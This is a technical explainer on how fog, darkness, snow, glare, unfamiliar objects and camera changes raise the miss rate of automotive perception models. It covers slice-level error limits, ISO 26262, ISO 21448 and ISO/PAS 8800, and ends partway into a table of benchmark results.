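# How changing conditions degrade automotive perception models, and the error limits set for critical slices

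## Perception models, distribution shift and slices

Automotive perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. A trained perception model does most of this work, taking data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and producing, for instance, a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians with their positions. Such models learn from labelled recordings and tend to miss more objects when the light, weather, place or objects differ from those recordings. Because an average score can hide this decline, developers also measure errors on narrower sets of test data, such as pedestrians at night, and set limits on the error they will accept there.

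### From sensor data to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Sensors collect raw data. The perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area, and estimates the positions and velocities of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their movement over the next several seconds, a planning module computes a trajectory for the vehicle, and a control layer converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the prediction module won't forecast that person's movement, and the planning module may route the car through the spot where the person is standing.

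A perception model can output a list of objects or, as *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, a map of free and occupied space. Most published error rates come from object detectors, which output lists. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) writes a detector's output for an image *x* as a set of triples (*b*, *c*, *s*), one for each object, where *b* is a box around the object, *c* is its class and *s* is a confidence score.

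The same perception output can feed several functions at once. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists automated emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and the check that the vehicle is on a road where a given feature may run. How much a missed detection matters depends partly on whether a driver is also monitoring the road. In the scale of driving automation that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses, the driver monitors the road up to Level 2. From Level 3 the system does so, with a person ready to take over, and at Level 4 the system also handles its own fallback.

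Newer "end-to-end" systems train perception and planning together. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with such an architecture, and argues that people exaggerate the contrast with the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's model fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and still outputs explicit objects, which Waymo uses to validate the system's behaviour during driving. Engineers can count missed pedestrians in such a design, but when a model outputs only a trajectory, they have to infer a miss from how the car drives.

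End-to-end design grew partly out of the complaint that perception modules may optimise detection scores that are "only weakly related to planning" (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). A standard detection score gives the same weight to a pedestrian behind a fence 80 metres away and to one stepping off the kerb. The complaint is fair, and it applies to nearly every error rate for perception models unless the evaluator first separates the objects that matter from the rest.

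### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The training examples come from a distribution P_S(*x*, *y*) over images *x* and labels *y*, while the examples on the road come from a different distribution, P_T(*x*, *y*). The two distributions can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies.

**Known objects can look different.** In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, while the right answer for any given input, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Fog is the usual road example. It removes the contrast between a pedestrian's coat and the background, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

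**Objects or conditions can become more or less frequent.** P(*y*) changes while the appearance of each class, P(*x* | *y*), stays the same. This is called label shift when the classes change in frequency. Deshmukh and colleagues give the example of two cities, one with more pedestrians than the other. A model trained in the city with fewer pedestrians has seen fewer examples of them, and its training has favoured classifying an ambiguous upright shape as background. Conditions can also change in frequency, for example when a fleet that drove mostly by day starts to drive at night.

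**An object may be absent from the training data.** *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) points out that driving datasets consist mostly of common urban objects, so they may not include a kangaroo on the road. If they don't, the model has no correct class for the animal and may misclassify it or fail to detect it.

The literature has no agreed names for these cases, so a claim that a method handles "semantic shift" can mean two different things. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, the term means the arrival of new classes, as in the kangaroo case. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known classes with unfamiliar attributes or in unfamiliar positions. Their examples are an overturned truck and people in winter clothes seen by a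 detector trained on summer images.

Real changes of scene also combine different kinds of distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a car that has to take a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route is closed. The lighting changes immediately, and the set of objects the car can encounter may change too. Snow changes how pedestrians look and also reduces the number of cyclists.

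Ferreira and colleagues stress, however, that the familiarity of data does not determine whether they are safe. A model may detect a pedestrian in an unusual costume but miss an ordinary one, half hidden by a parked van, on a street much like those in its training set. Detecting a shift is a reason to look for errors, but the errors must still be counted to know how many there are.

### Counting missed pedestrians

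To count errors, an evaluator compares the model's boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real objects. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1. If the model's box is the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to one side, the IoU is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. If it is off by half its width, the IoU is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Under the common requirement of an IoU of at least 0.5, the first box counts as a correct detection. The second counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection, meaning a reported object that is not there or is wrongly placed.

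Suppose a test set contains 20 real pedestrians. The detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and the system passes on only those above a set score, the confidence threshold. The outcome might look like this at three settings of the threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Boxes passed on | Correct | False | Pedestrians missed | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
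| 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 2 | 90% | 10% | 60% |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model finds, here 16 of 20 in the middle row. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real, 16 of 18 in the same row. All three rows describe the same model. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the miss rate from 40% to 10%, but also produces twelve false detections, any of which could make a car brake unnecessarily. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of false detections.

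Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which does not depend on a single threshold. For each class, they vary the threshold across its whole range, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision. mAP is the mean of these values over all classes. It combines misses, false detections and the ranking of confidence scores, and on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, it also rewards tight boxes. Ferreira and colleagues put the best mAP on COCO at around 63%, which therefore does not mean that the best detector missed 37% of the objects. Deshmukh and colleagues add that mAP does not break down into separate contributions from each example, so a gain in one part of the detector can hide a failure in another. A car on the road also runs its detector at a particular threshold, while mAP covers the whole range.

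These scores usually treat each frame, or image, separately, but a car records many frames during an encounter, which is its whole approach to one road user. The same per-frame miss rate, say 20%, can therefore leave very different numbers of pedestrians undetected. Software that tracks objects over time can bridge the gaps if the misses fall on scattered frames, but if they all fall on the same few people, those people may stay undetected until it is too late to brake.

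### Why the average is not enough

A slice is a subset of the test data whose members share stated properties, such as pedestrians at night within 30 metres. A slice is critical if an error in it can plausibly lead to serious harm.

Take a test set of 10,000 objects in which 2% belong to one such slice. The model misses 40% of the objects in the slice and 5% of all others. That makes 80 misses among 200 objects and 490 among the remaining 9,800, or 570 in total:

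0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%

Without the difficult slice, the overall miss rate would have been 5%. A model that misses two in five pedestrians at night therefore has an overall miss rate only slightly higher than that of a model without this weakness. Even if the model missed 80% of the objects in that slice, the overall rate would be only 6.5%.

The total miss rate can even improve while the slice gets worse. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the miss rate on the ordinary 98% from 5% to 4% but raises it in the slice from 40% to 60%. The total drops from 5.7% to about 5.1%, and a team that tracks only the total would release the new version. mAP offers partial protection because it weights all classes equally, however rare they are. But it doesn't weight conditions this way, so pedestrians at night and pedestrians at noon go into the same class average.

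The total miss rate depends on the mix of conditions as well as the model, so it can rise even when the model doesn't change. If the vehicle in this example moves to a service in which the slice makes up 20% of objects instead of 2%, its total miss rate rises to 12%, although the rate within each group stays the same. The rate within a slice carries over better to a new mix, provided that the objects in the slice still look the same.

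Test results often give the loss on a slice as a relative drop, a percentage of the score in clear conditions. If mAP falls from 60 in clear conditions to 51 in rain, it loses 9 points, a relative drop of 15%. The slice limit is the highest error rate or relative drop that a developer accepts on a slice before treating the model as degraded. People may quote a limit simply as "15 percent", but a 15% limit on the miss rate is a very different requirement from a 15% limit on the relative drop.

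### What the three standards cover

Three ISO documents each cover part of the safety of such systems. The oldest, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken circuit or a software bug. It grades the necessary safety measures in four integrity levels, from A to D. It also defines a common cause as a single event or root cause that makes two or more elements fail. A counterpart in perception would be low sun that dazzles two cameras at once, although neither camera is broken.

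A perception model can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as its makers intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which arise from an incomplete specification or insufficient performance, while ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components, mainly those that use machine learning. It offers principles for a project's own safety argument rather than detailed requirements for every application. A full series of standards is planned, and ISO registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as a new project on October 7, 2026.

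In ISO 21448, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developer has specified the driving system, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the weakness in perception that it exposed is called a performance insufficiency.

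Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show that how a hazard is treated can depend on which standard an engineer applies. In their example, a car drives on an ordinary road that runs close to a motorway and resembles it. The system wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and collide. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets no integrity level because such situations are rare and the driver, who remains responsible, can normally regain control. ISO 21448, however, requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for the same severity and controllability ratings.

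In that example, the car has left its ODD without recognising it. Distribution shift can also occur inside the ODD, because the training recordings may not cover everything the ODD specifies. A developer may specify a system for rain at night but have few recordings of pedestrians in those conditions. Testing cannot close this gap completely, because the possible images are too many and too varied. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a perception model over its whole ODD. The vehicle therefore also needs degradation detection, which means recognising while driving that its perception has become unreliable.

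## How darkness, weather and unfamiliar scenes lead to missed objects

Difficult conditions can make a perception model miss a pedestrian by removing information from the sensor data. They can also change how the pedestrian looks, so that a model trained on other scenes fails to use the information that remains. Bad weather usually does both. More training data helps with an unfamiliar appearance, but it can't restore light that never reached the camera.

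### How fog weakens a camera image and a lidar echo

Fog droplets scatter light. Less light from the pedestrian reaches the camera, and stray daylight enters the image in its place. A standard optical model, Koschmieder's law, describes both effects, and Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use it to add artificial fog to clear images:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

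Here J is the brightness of a point in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the point's light that crosses the distance d to the camera. The coefficient β grows with the density of the fog. If a dark coat is just in front of a pale wall, the fog adds the same amount of light to the camera's view of both. This added light cancels out in the difference between their brightnesses, which shrinks to t times its clear-air value. Since t falls exponentially with distance, contrast does too.

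Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t drops to 5%, so β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. Fog is officially visibility below one kilometre. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of the original contrast.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way to an object and once on the way back. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) derive from the sensor's optics that fog multiplies a solid object's clear-weather echo by exp(−2βd), where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient and d is the distance to the object. If a β of 0.03 per metre also holds at the laser's wavelength, an object 50 metres away returns exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-weather echo. That clear-weather echo already weakens with the square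 of the distance.

| Distance at 100 m visibility | Camera contrast left | Lidar echo left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 75 m | 11% | 1% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |

These percentages describe the signal and don't translate directly into miss rates. A pale coat against a dark hedge may still stand out with 22% of its contrast, while a grey coat against a grey road disappears much sooner. Similarly, a lidar registers an echo only if it rises above the sensor's noise, so it loses dark clothing before a reflective number plate. The formulas also assume uniform fog, but real fog is often patchy.

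Fog also reflects some of the laser light straight back. If the lidar records only the strongest echo and the fog's echo is stronger than the pedestrian's, the sensor records a point in empty air and misses the pedestrian. In one of the cases that Hahner and colleagues calculate, thick fog returns a stronger echo than a solid object only 30 metres away. In their recordings from real fog, false points fill the side of the road where open space lies behind a guardrail, but few appear on the other side, where a hill close to the road returns a strong echo. Recording the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest reduces the false points but does not eliminate them.

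These conditions cause object detectors both to miss objects and to report false ones. In the simulations in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), a lidar detector's range shrank as the fog thickened, and eventually it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car.

### Glare, darkness and dirt on the lens

Low sun or oncoming headlamps can push a whole region of a camera image to the maximum pixel value, so surfaces of different brightness get the same number. A pedestrian in that region has no contrast left, and later processing cannot restore it. A shorter exposure protects the bright region but turns the shadows black. The well-known alternative, according to *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is high dynamic range imaging, which combines several exposures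 to cover a wider span of brightness.

A camera loses some of the detail its sensor captures when it converts the raw measurements into an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels per colour. *Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots* (2022) reports that detection on raw data was 3.7 points more accurate in complex night scenes and 11.2 points more accurate for small objects. Image processing therefore accounts for part of the camera's apparent limits.

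On an unlit road, the camera depends on the car's headlamps. Their light spreads out on the way to the pedestrian and again on the way back, so the returning light falls with the fourth power of the distance, as Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) point out in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*. A person returns one sixteenth as much light at 60 metres as at 30 metres.

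In low light, noise becomes a problem. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That is about 3% of the signal at 1,000 electrons and about 32% at 10. The readout circuits add more noise. Cameras compensate for darkness by raising the gain, but this amplifies the noise along with the signal. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation in the Dark* (2024) describes how heavy noise creates false textures on both objects and background, which confuse a model trained on daytime images.

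*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) tests how much darkness a person detector tolerates. The detector's scores on real photographs hardly changed with the light level, mainly because the photographs contained so few people in very low light. Of the 9,650 people in the test data, fewer than 100 had pixels that averaged under 100 electrons. The researchers took 500 well-lit people and darkened each image in steps, reproducing the sensor's noise at every step. The detector's mAP fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons it found nobody. The artificial images seem to be a fair substitute for real ones, since the detector scored about the same on real and artificial dark images by most measures. The researchers did not raise the gain in this test, so a camera that adjusts itself may do better.

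Water on the windscreen distorts the image because each drop acts as a small lens. Jobert and colleagues placed single drops of increasing size in front of a pedestrian target. The detector's confidence started above 95% and fell below their 80% threshold once the drop was about 3 millimetres wide. The test used one target and hand-measured drops, and it comes from companies that make thermal cameras and car glass, so the exact size matters less than the mechanism. The drop's position also matters because a pedestrian on a collision course stays at nearly the same angle from the car. A drop that covers the pedestrian in one frame may therefore keep doing so until a wiper clears it.

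Dirt can affect every type of sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists mud and ice on a lidar's window, deposits on a radar's cover and condensation on a camera lens. It sorts sensor problems by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. Environmental faults such as dirt, glare and fog correspond to triggering conditions in ISO 21448, while hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262. The group has also released software with 94 routines that add such faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. So far they have shown what the damaged data look like, and other teams can use the routines to count the resulting missed objects.

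### Snow in lidar data and reflections in radar data

A snowflake returns a much weaker echo than a person at the same distance, but it may be far closer to the sensor. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models an echo's strength as increasing with the share of the beam the object covers and falling with the square of its distance. If a nearby flake returns the strongest echo, the lidar records a point at the flake and misses the object behind it.

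Falling snow also blocks the view and weakens the pulses that pass through it. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) notes that simulations mostly model this airborne snow and leave out settled snow. Settled snow is a problem more because it makes shapes unfamiliar than because it weakens the signal. A thick layer on a parked car changes its outline, and a bank of ploughed snow changes the shape of the road edge, even when the air is clear.

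Radar works much better in darkness and fog because its longer waves pass through the droplets. But it gives a coarser picture, especially in angle. A nearby object that reflects strongly also produces sidelobes, weaker false responses in directions where the object isn't. According to *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024), the sidelobes of close objects can be 20 decibels (100 times) more powerful than a distant pedestrian's echo. A simple power threshold high enough to reject such sidelobes would also reject the pedestrian.

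Radar signals also bounce off flat metal surfaces. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026) describes how reflections from guardrails create false detections called "ghost targets". A signal that travels directly to an object and back leaves and returns along the same line, while one that bounces off a guardrail may return from a different direction. The method uses this mismatch to identify ghost targets, but the mismatch is harder to estimate when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

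### From altered data to a missed object

A neural network processes sensor data in layers. Each layer computes features, which are numbers that indicate patterns such as edges, outlines or limbs, and the last layers turn these features into bounding boxes and confidence scores. Training tunes the last layers to the features that the training data produce. Fog or noise shifts the features, possibly outside the range the last layers were trained on.

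In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained lidar-radar detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on weather that the training data lacked. Their own method adds a network that uses the radar data to pull the lidar features back towards those typical of normal weather. Its average precision for three-dimensional boxes was 41.9% in fog and 26.3% in heavy snow, compared with 36.7% and 21.9% for L4DR, an existing detector. This fits the idea that shifted features cause some of the misses, but doesn't prove it, because the added network also uses the radar data in a new way, which could help for other reasons. Even with the correction, the score in heavy snow was only about half the 49.9% that the method reached in normal weather. Some of that gap may come from the test scenes rather than the weather, as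 the same detector scored 65.7% under overcast skies, which are hardly easier than normal weather.

Shifted features often lower the scores of real objects. Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 gives five pedestrians scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55 in clear weather. It reports all five. If fog lowers every score by 0.2, the last two fall to 0.45 and 0.35, and the detector misses 40% of the pedestrians although it still produces a correct box for each. The average precision on the foggy images may not change, because it depends only on whether real pedestrians rank above false candidates, so an evaluator who looks only at mAP would overlook this failure.

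Tracking software then combines the detections from single frames into a continuous path. It usually waits for several detections before it accepts a new object, since reacting to every isolated one would cause needless braking. If a tracker needs three detections in a row and misses occur at random, it takes about 4 frames on average to accept a pedestrian whom the detector finds in 90% of frames. At a 50% detection rate, it takes 14. With ten frames per second and a speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 5 metres before the tracker accepts the pedestrian at the 90% rate, and about 19 metres at the 50% rate.

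Missed detections in real driving aren't random. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes detections that come and go, or change sharply in confidence, between nearly identical frames. A tracker can bridge a short gap by assuming that a pedestrian keeps walking as before. If the pedestrian turns towards the road during the gap, the tracker puts them in the wrong place. After a longer gap, it drops them altogether.

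The model may also have learned to recognise objects by the wrong cues. Pedestrians in the training data mostly stand on pavements and crossings, so a network can come to rely on the background as well as on the person. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network identified a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto the picture, presumably because people held the guitars in the training photographs. The same reliance on context could lower the score of a pedestrian who climbs over a motorway barrier. It can also produce false detections, as when Jobert and colleagues' visible-light detector classified pictures of pedestrians on displays as real pedestrians.

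### Scarce examples and misplaced confidence

Training data contain few examples of the worst conditions, partly because fewer people go out in them. Mohamed and Huang note that foggy recordings are rare and show fewer vehicles and pedestrians per image. For training, they added fog to 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public dataset, but they could assemble only 1,140 images of real fog, with 3,362 labelled objects. For dirty lenses, *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) likewise names scarce data as the common obstacle.

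The usual training procedure makes models less reliable in rare conditions because it minimises the average error over all examples, weighted equally. If one image in a thousand shows fog, the model can do badly on foggy images with little effect on the average. A standard classification loss also doesn't distinguish harmless confusions from dangerous ones. Abrecht and colleagues point out that classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck. Developers can give rare or dangerous cases more weight or include them more often in training, although this may worsen results on ordinary scenes.

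Artificial examples offer some help. Mohamed and Huang found that a detector trained on artificial fog of five densities needed only 75% as many images to match one trained on a single density. Human judges preferred their images to those of an established method in 93% of comparisons, but looking right to people was evidently not enough to prepare a detector for real fog. With standard settings, training on artificial fog before real fog gave worse results than training on real fog alone. Raising the learning rate of the second stage tenfold made the combination better than real fog alone, but by at most 1.2 points of mAP, and even this gain is uncertain because the test used a single training run per setting.

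A driving system could cope better with a weak detector if the detector's confidence scores showed how likely each detection was to be correct. Ideally, about 80% of the objects that the model reports with a score of 0.8 should be real, as Burton (2022) describes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Neural networks usually need a separate correction, called calibration, to come close to this. Abrecht and colleagues note that the calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data, which is where reliable scores matter most.

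Part of the problem is how the scores are calculated. Many networks compute a raw score for each class, then use a function called softmax to convert these into percentages that add up to 100%. Suppose a pedestrian gets raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist", and 0 each for "car" and "background". Softmax gives "pedestrian" 92%. Now suppose a dog crosses the road and the model has no class for dogs. No class matches well, so every raw score is 2 points lower, at 2, −1, −2 and −2. "Pedestrian" still gets 92%, because softmax uses only the differences between the scores, so the percentage doesn't reflect how low they all are.

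Under distribution shift, a model can give low scores to real pedestrians and high scores to wrong predictions in the same image. Misses are harder for the rest of the system to handle because they leave no output for later software to check. That software can check a false detection, for instance by testing whether a pedestrian could have moved that fast.

### Adding up the error over all conditions

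The earlier calculation for a difficult slice and the remaining objects extends to any number of conditions. With p(*c*) as the frequency of condition *c* and e(*c*) as the miss rate in it, the sum is:

expected miss rate = Σ p(*c*) · e(*c*)

Burton's definition of acceptable safety has the same form. The probabilities of all inputs on which the system meets its requirements must add up to at least a set level.

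A shift in conditions can raise the overall miss rate by making known difficult conditions more frequent or by introducing new ones. Suppose the development data contain 80% day scenes, with a miss rate of 4%, and 20% night scenes, with a miss rate of 15%. The expected miss rate is 6.2%. The fleet then moves to a region with 60% day scenes, 30% night scenes and 10% dense fog. The development data included no dense fog, and the model misses 40% of objects in it. The overall miss rate rises to 10.9%. Night scenes now make up a third of the day and night scenes instead of a fifth, which raises the combined miss rate for those scenes from 6.2% to about 7.7%. Fog accounts for the rest of the increase.

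The developer could have predicted the rise due to night driving before the first car arrived, because it already knew the miss rate at night and could have estimated the new frequency of night driving from local traffic statistics. It could not have calculated the rise due to fog, because nobody had measured the 40% miss rate in fog. Measuring that rate requires recordings of real fog, and reducing it takes further work.

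Not every condition has a clear name like "fog". *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for dividing a rise in error into three parts. The first comes from hard examples that were common in training and have become more frequent, and the second from examples that were rare or absent in training. The third arises when the relation between the input and the right answer has changed, as when a road sign of the same shape and colour has a different meaning across a border. A team can use this breakdown to decide whether to reweight its existing data, collect new recordings or revise its labels.

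All such sums depend on frequencies that nobody knows exactly. Burton stresses that the true distribution of inputs on the road "can never be perfectly characterized". In practice, testers count failures over a set of recordings, weighting each one equally. This gives the right failure rate only if conditions occur as often in the recordings as they do on the road.

### Unfamiliar people, places and cameras

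Many shifts happen in perfect visibility. People may appear in clothes or postures that were missing from a detector's training data. A worker kneeling beside a manhole, for example, has a low, wide outline instead of a tall, narrow one. Wheelchair users appear less often in recordings than people on foot, so a model has fewer examples from which to learn to detect them. Abrecht and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness as well as safety.

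New kinds of vehicle can also cause misclassifications rather than misses. When electric scooters arrived, many datasets had no class for them, and detectors would generally label their riders as pedestrians. The car still detects a person, but if its prediction module assumes walking speed, it will predict that the rider will reach the crossing several seconds later than they do. A move to another country brings unfamiliar signs, road markings and vehicles all at once. The harm depends on how the model classifies them. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that has never been trained on a certain sign that orders drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means "stop", the car still behaves correctly.

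The developer can also cause a shift by changing the camera. A pedestrian's height in pixels is proportional to focal length, so a wider lens with half the focal length makes everyone appear half as tall. People who were large enough to detect at 80 metres now reach that size only at 40 metres.

The camera's mounting position matters because a single-camera model can learn to judge distance from where a person's feet appear in the image. On a flat road, the feet appear below the horizon by an angle that is roughly the camera's height divided by the distance. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on images from vans with the camera 1.9 metres above the road, then uses it in a car with the camera at 1.3 metres, without correcting for the difference. A pedestrian 30 metres from the car appears at the angle that corresponded to 44 metres in the vans. The model detects the person but places them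 14 metres too far away, which may delay braking. Vibration and heat can also move a camera out of alignment over years of use.

Developers can control a change of camera, unlike changes in fashion or weather. Abrecht and colleagues see an advantage in training on data from several sensor types and mounting positions, since this can make a model less dependent on any one of them.

### How engineers record such failures

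Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch have catalogued these weaknesses as fourteen "safety concerns", up from nine in an earlier version. A safety concern is a source of weakness in the network that a triggering condition can expose. In the example of the unknown stop sign, the concern is that the training data lacked such signs, and the triggering condition is one appearing on the road.

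| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | The ODD is too complex to specify in full; the data cover it insufficiently; the world changes over time |
| Data and their preparation | Test data leak into development; labels are poor; the data are biased; the data come from a different domain than the one in use |
| Properties of the network | Design choices in training have side effects; uncertainty is hard to quantify; small changes in input cause large changes in output; people cannot follow how the network reaches its answer |
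| Analysis and evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation diverge; metrics ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown |

Several of these concerns affect how accurately misses are measured, rather than causing them. If nearly identical frames from one drive are in both the training and test data, the test will understate the effect of new scenes. Poor labels distort the count of misses in both directions, particularly in the dark, where human annotators also have trouble seeing people. The catalogue doesn't rank the concerns or estimate how often each leads to a miss, so a team has to measure which ones matter for its own system.

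Burton, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, shows how such an analysis might look for pedestrian detection. The requirement is that the system detect each pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of N images, often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Engineers then list each type of error with the model's underlying insufficiency, its cause, the countermeasures during development and driving, and a metric for each countermeasure. In simplified wording, the excerpt that Burton gives contains these entries:

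| Error class | Insufficiency | Cause | Countermeasure in development (metric) | Countermeasure while driving (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little human oversight | Balanced training data (coverage of the ODD) | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated softmax scores | Temperature scaling (remaining error and accuracy rates) | None |
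| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in input | Training on deliberately disturbed images (robustness to disturbance) | Robustness certificates (size of disturbance covered) |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little human oversight | Balanced training data (coverage of the ODD) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
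| False detection | Reliance on misleading cues | Chance correlations in training data | Changes to the training data (separation of concepts inside the model) | Plausibility checks (diagnostic coverage) |
| False detection | Poor generalisation | Distribution shift | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (diagnostic coverage) |

Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one constant before softmax, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence. Developers choose the constant using labelled data, and one that suits clear days may be wrong in fog. Diagnostic coverage is the share of errors that the system catches while driving. For missed pedestrians, the table lists comparison with other sensors as a way to catch the error, but Burton warns that some misses may have no effective countermeasure during driving, which places greater demands on training. Because the system can filter out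 false detections more easily, Burton suggests accepting some more of them to reduce misses.

The excerpt lists distribution shift only as a cause of false detections, but fog shows that it should also be listed under missed pedestrians. For the pedestrian 50 metres away at 100 metres' visibility, the insufficiency would be low scores for faint outlines, caused by both the scarcity of foggy training images and the loss of signal. A suitable metric would be the miss rate for each band of visibility, measured at the confidence threshold the car actually uses. Balanced training data address only the scarcity. For the lost signal, Burton's text mentions driving more slowly in certain weather, a countermeasure outside the perception model. A car slow enough to stop within 25 metres can rely on detecting the pedestrian at that distance, where 47% of the contrast and 22% of the lidar echo remain.

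## Measured losses by condition and by road user

When researchers test a detector in good and bad conditions, the measured loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half the score. The loss depends on the condition and the type of road user, but also on how the test averages over classes and how closely a predicted box must match the labeled one.

### From clear days to fog, rain, snow and night

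Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in other conditions without adjustment. The 12,424 training images and 3,563 clear daytime test images came from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video from the United States. For the other conditions, they used 490 images of fog, 1,661 of rain, 496 of snow and 487 of night from ACDC, an ETH Zurich dataset. The target classes were cars, buses, trucks and people, and the minimum IoU was the usual 0.5.

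Three of the detectors, YOLOv8n (small), YOLOv8m (medium) and the newer YOLO11m (medium), belong to the YOLO family, which finds all objects in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network that language models are based on.

| Detector | mAP, clear day | Relative drop in fog | In rain | In snow | At night |
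|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was by far the worst condition for every detector, while fog seemed almost harmless. Both results depend heavily on mAP giving equal weight to each of the four classes. At night, YOLO11m's score fell by 78% for buses and 91% for trucks, but by 22% for cars and 35% for people. Only 57 of the 2,908 labelled objects in the night images are buses and 22 are trucks, yet these two classes account for nearly three quarters of the drop in mAP. If mAP were averaged over cars and people alone, it would fall by 27% instead of 54%.

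In fog, the averaging hides a loss. YOLO11m's score for people fell by 10%, but its scores for buses and trucks rose, so the mAP stayed about the same. The fog images contain just 23 buses, too few for that rise to mean much. The figures for people alone are more useful:

| Condition | People in the test | Average precision | Relative drop | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
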